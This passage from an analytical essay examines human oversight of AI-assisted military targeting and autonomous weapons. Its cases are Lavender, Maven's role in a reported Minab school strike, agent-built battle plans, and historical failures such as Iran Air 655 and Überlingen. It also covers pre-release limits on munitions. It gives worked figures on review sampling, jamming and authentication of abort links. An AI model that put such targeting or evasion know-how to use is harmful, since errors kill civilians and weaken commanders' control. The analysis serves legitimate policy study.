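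RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems. B.'s account is good evidence of how he worked, but weaker evidence of how every unit did. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, while others said the list came into wider use at about that time.

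### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Reports differ on how many targets the software proposed on the first day. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) mentions hundreds of sets of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a figure of roughly 1,000 targets.

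Maven used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, to rank the targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times. A draft saves a lawyer time, but the lawyer then begins the review with an argument in favour of the strike.

Officials mostly claim gains in speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems. People involved in a Pentagon investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff once spent hours preparing target lists, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

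That investigation concerns the worst known error of the campaign. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US intelligence still classified it as military. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database.

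O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. The public knows of them only through officials who worked on the investigation and spoke anonymously. These officials blamed outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and over-reliance on AI. Some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain why they had expected this.

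Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, former military officials had also blamed people rather than AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no report has established that AI independently decided to attack the school.

These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database and Maven passed it on, while some of the staff who relied on Maven assumed it would catch such mistakes. Their assumption is a form of automation bias, although the officials' accounts don't show how much it contributed compared with the other failures. Military Times also cites a figure of roughly 60% for Maven's accuracy in identifying objects, but this has little bearing on Minab, where the known error was an outdated classification.

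More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check the database entry against other sources, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website. Either would have given them good reason to stop the strike. Rereading the entry would only have shown them the same wrong label. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting its record.

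Two other safeguards might have led someone to recheck the target. US targeting doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone used it before the strike. In recent years, specialists in preventing civilian harm had also routinely reviewed targets. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and none reviewed the Minab site. The officials were not sure that such a review would have flagged a problem.

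United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Commanders may have wanted so many strikes on the first day because they needed surprise, but that doesn't explain why nobody had corrected the record of a fixed site in the years before.

### More reviewers, ranking and sampling

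An army that can't check every target thoroughly could add reviewers, concentrate on the doubtful cases or check a sample. To compare these methods, suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A ten-minute check of a wrong target catches the error 80% of the time, and a 20-second check catches it 10% of the time. The 200 targets with the lowest confidence scores include 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

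| Method | Reviewer-hours | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on every target | 6 | 5 | 45 |
| Ten minutes on every target | 167 | 40 | 10 |
| Ten minutes on the 200 least certain | 33 | 24 | 26 |
| Ten minutes on a random 100 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

Even with enough reviewers to check every target, ten wrong ones would get through. A second reviewer for each target could cut that to two, but only if the two reviewers tended to miss different things. If both relied on the same outdated record, the second would add nothing. Commanders may also use the extra reviewers to approve more strikes instead of checking each one more carefully. B. said his superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets.

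Of the three ten-minute methods in this example, ranking by confidence catches the most errors per hour of work. However, it depends on the software giving lower confidence scores to its errors. An old database entry may contain nothing that lowers the software's confidence, and a phone that a militant has given to his brother still has the militant's call history. If the 50 errors were spread evenly across the list, the same 33 hours of work would catch only eight of them.

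Armies can instead rank targets by importance to decide which ones to verify. Another of the Israeli officers argued that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time only when the target was a senior commander. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid wasting an opportunity, but it doesn't protect a civilian whom the software has mistaken for a junior militant, or his family.

Checking a sample measures how often the software is wrong but leaves most of the errors on the list. If a list of 1,000 targets contains one school, a random sample of 100 will miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling is more useful when commanders decide beforehand what error rate would halt the strikes, and take a new sample whenever the data or the software's threshold for selecting targets changes. By the officers' account, the army instead used one sample of Lavender's targets as a reason to stop checking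 targets individually.

### The case for the software

Defenders of these systems argue that people make poor targeting decisions too, especially when tired or angry. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Israeli military said that another of its systems, the Gospel, found targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules for AI weapons, calls Maven the clearest example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. Analysts had far more drone video than they could watch, and software helped them find what mattered.

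This argument is most persuasive for software that looks for reasons not to strike. After Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies and disqualifying facts. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. Software can make this comparison for every target on a long list, leaving people more time for the ones that don't match.

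But these tools help only if commanders spend the time saved on hard cases. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces currently use targeting systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible. Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon sped up the production of its target lists and cut the staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm.

Accuracy per target can also improve while the total harm grows. If analysts produce 1,000 targets with an 8% error rate, 80 are wrong. If software cuts the error rate to 5% but produces 4,000 targets, 200 are wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra 3,000 strikes were worth making.

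Investigators could test the defenders' claim by establishing what each strike hit, including strikes that nobody complained about, and comparing error rates for similar targets with and without the software. Distinguishing an 8% error rate from a 5% one would take roughly 1,000 strikes in each group, far fewer than US forces carried out in Iran. Investigators would also need records of how long reviewers spent on each target, which sources they opened, and which targets they rejected and why. Planting known errors in practice lists would show how many a reviewer catches in 20 seconds and how many in ten minutes.

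Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make such mistakes faster. Without checks on the results, an army can't tell whether its software makes targeting better or worse.

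### When software proposes whole plans

Checking software's work gets harder when it does more than recommend targets. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. Richard and colleagues describe five hypothetical uses of such agents in military command, which illustrate what a reviewer would have to check.

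In one scenario, software proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that can be moved without harm. The other is protecting the main attacking force, which would lose that protection an hour before its attack. Both proposals look like routine reassignments, so the reviewer has to know the whole battle plan to see which one is harmful.

In another, separate agents work on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and a coordinating agent combines their work into one plan. Each part may be sound by itself but assume a different timetable or different positions for the same forces. The reviewer therefore has to check the parts against one another as well as individually. For *n* parts, the number of checks is

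*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2

A plan with three parts requires six checks, and one with ten parts requires 55. At two minutes per check, the smaller plan takes 12 minutes and the larger one almost two hours. Staff officers used to catch many of these conflicts when they talked to one another, but the coordinating agent replaces those conversations.

A reviewer can't confirm that a plan is right by running the software again, because the same inputs can produce a different plan each time. The reviewer may also have to examine how the software built its picture of the situation. In a naval scenario, an agent selects which sensors to use and carries its conclusions over from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over can't tell which parts of the picture were observed and which the agent inferred. An independent check would require going back to the sensors, including any the agent didn't use.

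The agents also set the pace of the work. In the scenario with the two units, they propose new assignments whenever a unit finishes a task, suffers losses or becomes available. They therefore make the most proposals when the fighting is heaviest, which is when the officers have the least time to check each one.

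## When human intervention makes the outcome worse

An operator with a working link, enough time and full attention can still do harm by stepping in. Some people therefore argue that on certain tasks the power to intervene should be smaller, even where supervision is possible. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the task in question, people's interventions do more harm than they prevent, counting wrong decisions, delay and exposure to the enemy.
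2. No cheaper remedy, such as a better display or more training, would change that.
3. The power to intervene should therefore be narrowed.

Narrowing can mean removing the control altogether, but it can also mean forbidding one kind of order for half a minute.

People often support the first premise by pointing out that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person. That isn't enough, because a person with a worse record overall may still catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the machine acts wrongly in a share *m* of cases. The supervisor stops a share *c* of those wrong actions, but also a share *a* of the right ones. If a wrong action does harm *H* and stopping a right one costs *L*, supervision is worthwhile only when

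*mcH* > (1 − *m*)*aL* + *D*

where *D* is the cost of delay and exposure per action. Take 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor who stops half of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones prevents 10 mistakes and causes 49. Leaving *D* aside, that is worthwhile only if a wrong action is about five times as bad as a stopped right one. It may well be if the wrong action kills a friendly pilot and the stopped one lets a drone hit an empty warehouse. If the stopped action lets a missile hit a crowded ship, the same supervisor makes things worse.

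### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. The cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's reports.

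| | Recorded data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet, climbing | Below 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civil code | Code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airport and left it there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

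The crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. The inquiry attributed it to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. Some later analysts suspect a mix-up of track numbers. The computers had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who asked about the old number would have been told about the American aircraft. The display didn't help, because the large screens omitted altitude and the crew had to read it from a small panel and work out for themselves whether the airliner was climbing or descending.

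This only partly supports the first premise. Aegis displayed the data and left the judgement to the crew, so they did not overrule a correct decision by the system. Its automatic mode might have spared the airliner, depending on the criteria the captain would have entered. A rule against firing at any aircraft sending a civil code would have spared it, but an Iranian fighter pilot could then have sent a civil code too.

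The second premise is false. A display that showed the aircraft climbing would have been a simple remedy. The captain of the *Sides*, a less advanced American frigate nearby, judged the airliner to be no threat, so a person could make the correct judgment that morning, although his crew was not in a gun battle.

### The Überlingen collision

A collision over southern Germany in 2002 is better evidence for the argument. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which sends a query to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It calculates each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and reads its altitude from the reply. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before the aircraft meet. At cruising altitude, when that time falls to about 35 seconds, the two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one instructs its pilots to climb and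 the other instructs its pilots to descend.

On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo jet were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was working two screens alone, with his main telephone lines and part of his warning system out of service for maintenance.

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS alerts both crews to the other aircraft |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
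| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller did not knowingly overrule TCAS. He gave his order seven seconds before TCAS issued its instructions, and he had no display that would have shown them to him. If the Boeing had stayed level, his order would have prevented the collision, with the Tupolev passing about 1,100 feet below. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because both descended, the Tupolev on the controller's order and the Boeing on its TCAS instruction.

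The Tupolev's manuals were ambiguous about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way 17 months earlier, but the international rules changed only after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless that would endanger the aircraft. A controller who knows that a crew is responding to TCAS must not give the crew a conflicting instruction.

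More staff and working telephones would have made the conflict less likely, but a controller who can't see what TCAS has ordered can always contradict it by accident. The remedy was to narrow the controller's power. This gave up little human control, because the limit applies for less than a minute and the pilot still flies the aircraft.

The example applies poorly to air defence because TCAS depends on cooperation. Both aircraft report their true heights and both crews want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy would send a false height.

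### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with Auto GCAS in 2014 to prevent these crashes. Its computer continually compares the jet's path with a stored terrain map and calculates where an automatic recovery would take the aircraft. When that recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

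A jet that dives at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 217 metres of height every second. Pulling out at that force takes roughly another 800 metres:

*v*²(1 − cos θ) / 4*g* = 250² × 0.5 / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 800 m

A pilot who has passed out may need 15 seconds or more to recover, by which time the jet has lost over 3 kilometres of altitude, and a warning is useless to an unconscious pilot. In 2016 an instructor in Arizona shouted at an unconscious student to recover, but the system pulled the student's jet out of its dive.

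Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by the early 2020s. Because the system waits so long before it acts, most of them would have crashed without it, though one or two might have woken in time.

The designers' first aim was for the system to do no harm, their second was for it to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was for it to avoid a crash. A pilot who flies low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting, so it had to act later than an alert pilot would. The pilot can also override it with a switch on the control stick. The case is strong evidence that a machine should sometimes take over from a person, but the Air Force got this benefit while still letting the pilot take back control.

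### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a Patriot battery.

By the next day, the leading theory among people familiar with the case had shifted from a missile fired from the ground to a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal then quoted an official who said that one F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. An unconfirmed video appears to show the two types of aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. In The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly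 Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot could believe in one accidental launch, but not three. He thought a ground controller might have persuaded the pilot that the F-15s were enemy aircraft, but found even that barely plausible. Others have speculated, without direct evidence of a motive, that the pilot acted on purpose.

The investigation has not publicly established why the pilot failed to identify the jets. The reason was still unknown in June, according to The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026), and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, found no full explanation by late September. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

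If a pilot did fire the missiles, the case supports the first premise a little. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally question the other aircraft electronically and then, if no friendly reply comes, identify it by eye. Software could have enforced the first step by blocking a launch against an aircraft that answered correctly. But nobody has said whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, and the block would not have worked if they were off. Pilots can also misidentify aircraft by eye, as two American F-15 pilots did in 1994 when they shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

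The early reports also show how easily a case like this can be used as evidence for the wrong side of the argument. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated a Patriot as the likely cause and used the incident to warn about automated weapons. If the later account is right, no Patriot was involved.

The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that a preliminary investigation blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* said such near misses were common there because pilots who defend ships have to fly close to incoming drones. The military has not explained how much of the targeting was automatic,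 so the loss is not yet evidence for or against human intervention.

These cases can't show how often human intervention does harm, because reports are seldom written when a pilot checks again and holds fire. The *Gettysburg* case also had simpler remedies, since Air Force Times reported that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the mistake.

### Exposure through an open link

The term *D* in the inequality includes the risk that an enemy will trace, jam or hijack the radio channel through which a weapon accepts orders in flight. This risk has nothing to do with judgement, and a weapon without a radio link avoids it.

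How much a link reveals to an enemy depends on what the link is for. Live video requires the drone to transmit constantly. With an abort channel, the drone only listens, which reveals nothing, and the operator transmits only to call off an attack. But an operator without video needs another source of information, such as a second drone, to know when to abort.

Designers can also limit what a hijacker would gain. If the channel accepts only an order to abort, a forged message can stop an attack but can't redirect the weapon. Authentication makes forgery difficult. The operator's radio adds a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the weapon ignores any message whose code doesn't match. With a 64-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Each message also needs a number that hasn't been used before, or an enemy could record a genuine abort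 order and replay it during the next attack.

None of this stops jamming. If a weapon attacks unless it receives an abort signal, jamming near the target removes the operator's veto but doesn't protect the target. If the weapon needs continuous contact to attack, jamming does protect the target, so the argument from lost links applies again. The exposure argument is good against constant video from a cheap drone whose crew would be in danger, but weak against a short, authenticated abort signal. The main exception is secrecy, since a submarine crew that wants to stay hidden may be unwilling to transmit even once.

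*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) argues more broadly for less intervention. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They prefer mission command, a practice rooted in the Prussian army, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates choose the method. Steering every drone by hand does waste a commander's attention, but mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to depart from the plan when it stops making sense. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and answer "yes and no" for several.

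### One flaw across a whole fleet

The best-known argument against removing the person is that a mistake can then spread further. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon works lawfully and well in most conditions, then considers what happens when it fails. Its "damage potential" is the harm it can do before someone corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. A weapon that needs approval for each attack gives a person the chance to notice a problem before the next one, while an autonomous weapon may continue until it runs out of ammunition. If every weapon of that type has the same flaw, they may all fail together, and Scharre warns of "mass fratricide".

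The comparison of error rates changes when the software can make every weapon err at once. Suppose 100 weapons each attack one target per mission. People decide wrongly 5% of the time, independently of one another. The software is normally wrong 1% of the time, but on some missions it meets conditions that make every weapon choose wrongly.

| How often the shared flaw appears | Wrong attacks per mission, software | Wrong attacks per mission, people |
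|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 5 |
| 1 mission in 50 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 mission in 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 mission in 10 | 11 | 5 |

If one mission in 50 ends with 100 wrong attacks, the software still does better on average than the people. But the people would make 12 or more mistakes on fewer than one mission in 100. A commander who cares only about the average would choose the software, while one who must avoid even a single disaster might not.

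Testing could in principle show which row applies. If the flaw did not appear in about 75 missions, testers could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one mission in 25. But the test missions would have to resemble real ones, including what an enemy does to provoke the flaw. Scharre argues that complex systems have too many possible interactions for anyone to test them all, and he considers some failure inevitable over a long enough period.

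The table makes people look more reliable than they are in one respect, because their mistakes aren't independent either. Reviewers who rely on the same outdated record will approve the same wrong target, and the false tracks of 2003 misled more than one Patriot crew. The Kuwaiti pilot, if the reports are right, made the same mistake three times in a row. Human approval limits a shared error only when the people have different information or enough time between attacks to see the results.

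However, a supervisor who is poor at judging single attacks may still notice a run of bad ones. If the 100 weapons attack at ten a minute and the supervisor needs two minutes to see the pattern and stop them all, there are 20 wrong attacks instead of 100. So even if an army takes away an operator's veto over each shot because the operator uses it badly, it could still have good reason to keep a switch that stops the whole fleet.

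### The crash of 6 May 2010

Software can also do damage when no single program is faulty. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the selling program sell faster. Prices in related markets fell too, and the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of them within the hour.

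Some researchers disagree with the regulators' account and think the big sale mattered less than the unsettled market around it. US prosecutors also later charged a trader in London whose false orders had pushed prices down that day. But nobody disputes how fast prices fell, and opposing autonomous weapons could trigger each other's responses in a similar way.

The crash offers only limited support for live supervision, because an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted the fall in futures. It paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. People acted later, when the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The case therefore supports automatic brakes and reversible actions. Two fleets of weapons would have no exchange that could pause them both, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

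### What people notice

Designers can't write a rule for a situation they haven't imagined, but a person in that situation may recognise that something is wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

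Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. People remember him because he was right, and another officer with the same doubts might have passed the warning on. But he used knowledge about how a nuclear war would begin, which the system lacked.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) bases his case for human judgement on a mistake he made during a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. After 20 hours of fighting, he gave permission to fire when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. His men wounded two fellow Rangers. He accepts that software which compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to infer intent, for example whether a child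 crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

His story doesn't show that a person judges such scenes better than a machine, since he had every advantage and was still wrong. His claim that AI is structurally unable to judge them is also too strong to rest on current systems, which change quickly. His argument is more useful as a guide to testing. A test would have to check whether a weapon can tell what a person is about to do, not only whether it can tell a rifle from a broom in photographs.

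Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. A force that limits people's power to intervene has to decide who would take responsibility instead, whether or not the limit improves accuracy. It could be the officer who switched the system on, but only if that officer could have known how it would behave.

Bode and Watts argue for limiting the automation, the opposite of what supporters of narrower intervention conclude from the same kind of failure. All three airliner shootdowns they study, including Iran Air 655, followed a human decision to fire, but they think the operators were "set up to fail". They want international law to require operators to understand how a system picks its targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know the situation around it, and to be able to question its choices. These requirements are reasonable for a battery near civil air routes, but a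 pilot who is unconscious in a dive can't meet any of them, which is why Auto GCAS is useful.

### Which tasks favour each side

Four properties explain most of the difference between these cases: whether the goal is narrow, whether the machine operates in conditions its makers have tested, whether a mistaken action can be undone, and whether the target is clear.

| Task | Narrow goal | Tested conditions | Reversible | Clear target |
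|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a fighter out of a dive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping two airliners apart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship alone at sea | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Shooting down aircraft in shared airspace | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Attacking people in a street | No | No | No | No |

In the first two rows, it is better to let the machine act. A mistaken pull-up loses a pilot a few seconds and perhaps a bombing run, and the ground, unlike an enemy, doesn't use deception. In the last row, it is better for a person to decide, or for there to be no attack. The choice is less clear for the ship, because its crew may have no time to judge but can choose when to allow automatic fire.

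A narrow goal doesn't help much if the target is unclear. The Patriot system had the narrow task of shooting down missiles, and it still hit a Tornado aircraft. Testing also gives less assurance against an enemy, who will look for conditions the testers left out.

In shared airspace, it may be better to restrict the power to fire but not the power to stop an engagement. A launch could require both the operator and the software to classify the target as hostile. If the software misclassifies 2% of friendly aircraft and the operator 10%, and their mistakes are independent, both will misclassify only 0.2%. This requirement would also let more threats through, because if each recognises 95% of real attackers, both will approve fire against only about 90%. That might be acceptable for a battery beside an air corridor, but probably not for a ship with eight missiles on the way.

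## Limits set before a system is released

When nobody can supervise a weapon while it operates, a commander can still decide beforehand what it may do. The commander can take time to think and consult advisers, but will not know exactly what the weapon will encounter.

An autonomous weapon strikes when something matches its target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target, so whoever activates it doesn't know which object it will hit, or when or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) start from this uncertainty in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They propose three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, control of the surroundings (such as warning civilian ships to stay away), and supervision by a person who can step in. They expect most uses to need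 all three.

### What each limit does

| Limit | What it prevents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attacks on objects unlike the target | Sensors and software that recognise the target |
| Area | Attacks outside the area | Accurate navigation |
| Duration | Attacks after the situation has had time to change | A clock or a fuel supply |
| Number of engagements | Endless repetition of a mistake | A counter, or a single warhead |
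| Conditions for stopping | Attacks after a fault or a departure from the plan | Sensors that can detect the condition |

An enemy can attack the systems that a limit depends on. If jamming or spoofing disrupts satellite navigation, a drone may leave its permitted area while its software still registers it as inside. A time limit is harder to defeat because a clock needs no outside signal. Physical limits, such as a short range, are even harder to defeat. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) points out that a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

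A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage but does not make any single attack more accurate. The limit has to apply to the whole group of munitions, because twenty munitions limited to one attack each can still repeat the same error twenty times.

Stopping conditions work only for events that the weapon can detect. A munition can detect that 30 minutes have passed, but not that a ceasefire has begun.

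Landmines show what can happen when some of these limits are missing. A mine stays in one place and explodes once, but an ordinary mine has no time limit, and anyone who steps on an anti-personnel mine can set it off. Boulanin and colleagues judge that the fences and warning signs armies put up did not protect civilians effectively, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

### A 30-minute search over a 5 km square

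Suppose a commander releases a munition to search a square 5 km on each side for up to 30 minutes and attack the first tank it finds. It has one warhead and no radio link. At release, the commander needs to know at least:

- which friendly or civilian vehicles in the square could match the target profile
- how often the software mistakes such vehicles for tanks in this terrain and weather
- who is likely to be within reach of the blast
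- how old all this information is
- what the munition will do if it finds nothing.

Knowing what is in the square at release is not enough, because vehicles can drive in. A vehicle that can travel a distance *d* during the search could start anywhere within *d* of the square's edge. For a square with sides of length *s*, the area the commander would have to check is

*s*² + 4*sd* + π*d*²

At 40 km/h, a vehicle can travel 20 km in half an hour, so the area is about 1,680 square kilometres, or 67 times the size of the square. Halving the sides of the square reduces the area only to about 1,460 square kilometres, while cutting the search to ten minutes reduces it to about 300. These are upper limits, since vehicles mostly keep to roads, but when traffic moves fast, shortening the search can matter more than shrinking the square.

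No commander can check 1,680 square kilometres for every munition, so the decision usually rests on an estimate of traffic. Suppose the square contains no bulldozers or tractors at release, two an hour drive in at random, and the software mistakes 5% of them for tanks. If λ is the number that arrive per hour, *t* the length of the search in hours and *p* the share that the software mistakes, the chance of at least one mistake is

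1 − exp(−λ*tp*)

where exp is the exponential function. The formula assumes that the munition examines every vehicle that enters and doesn't find a real tank first, so it overstates the risk somewhat. All the figures in the table are invented, and each row after the first changes one thing.

| Plan | Lookalikes expected | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 5 km square, by day | 1 | 4.9% |
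| Search lasts 10 minutes | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| Square has 2.5 km sides | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Search at night, with a tenth of the traffic | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Better sensors, which mistake 1% of lookalikes | 1 | 1.0% |

All four changes together would reduce the chance to about one in 6,000, but only if the road is quiet that night. If shelling drives farming families onto the road with their tractors, and traffic is a hundred times heavier than expected, the risk rises about a hundredfold.

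Limits also make the weapon less useful. If the munition flies at 100 km/h and examines a strip 300 metres wide, it can cover at most 15 of the 25 square kilometres in half an hour, and only five in ten minutes. It could search the smaller square completely in less than 13 minutes, but a commander can choose that square only if they know roughly where the tank is.

Even a correctly identified tank may no longer be a proper target. Its crew may have climbed out to surrender, friendly troops may have captured it, or a family may be sheltering behind it. In each case, the tank may still look the same to the munition's sensors.

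Boulanin and colleagues therefore treat an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon. From then on, anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger, even if the sensors haven't found it yet. Under another reading of the law, the attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. The commander has to judge the whole half-hour before release under the first reading, whereas under the second the attack would begin when nobody is there to judge it.

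### Control that comes before the act

Wood argues that a person can control a weapon without watching it. He compares this to setting an office thermostat. Someone who sets it in the morning controls the temperature all day, even if they can't change the setting later. If they forget that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room, they still have control but have used it badly.

He applies the same reasoning to a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and releases a weapon that can do it. The weapon carries out the soldier's decision, so the soldier is responsible for the result. Using a distinction from Sean Welsh, he argues that people must control the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the machine applies them. The soldier must also understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it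 will do.

Wood argues that requiring direct control over every attack would in effect be a ban. It would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

This is a good answer to the claim that control must happen at the same time as the act. But Wood's idea of control is undemanding. He says someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently. So a weapon can be under control in his sense and still be far too dangerous to release. He accepts this and says his argument is not necessarily a case for using such weapons.

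Boulanin and colleagues set a stricter test. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack. The person firing into the air would fail it. The commander in the worked example might pass on a closed battlefield, but not beside a busy farm road. They give no figure for what counts as reasonable certainty, so two armies could apply the test to the same munition and reach different answers.

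### Directives modelled on medicine

In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes putting such decisions in writing in an "advance control directive", which would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

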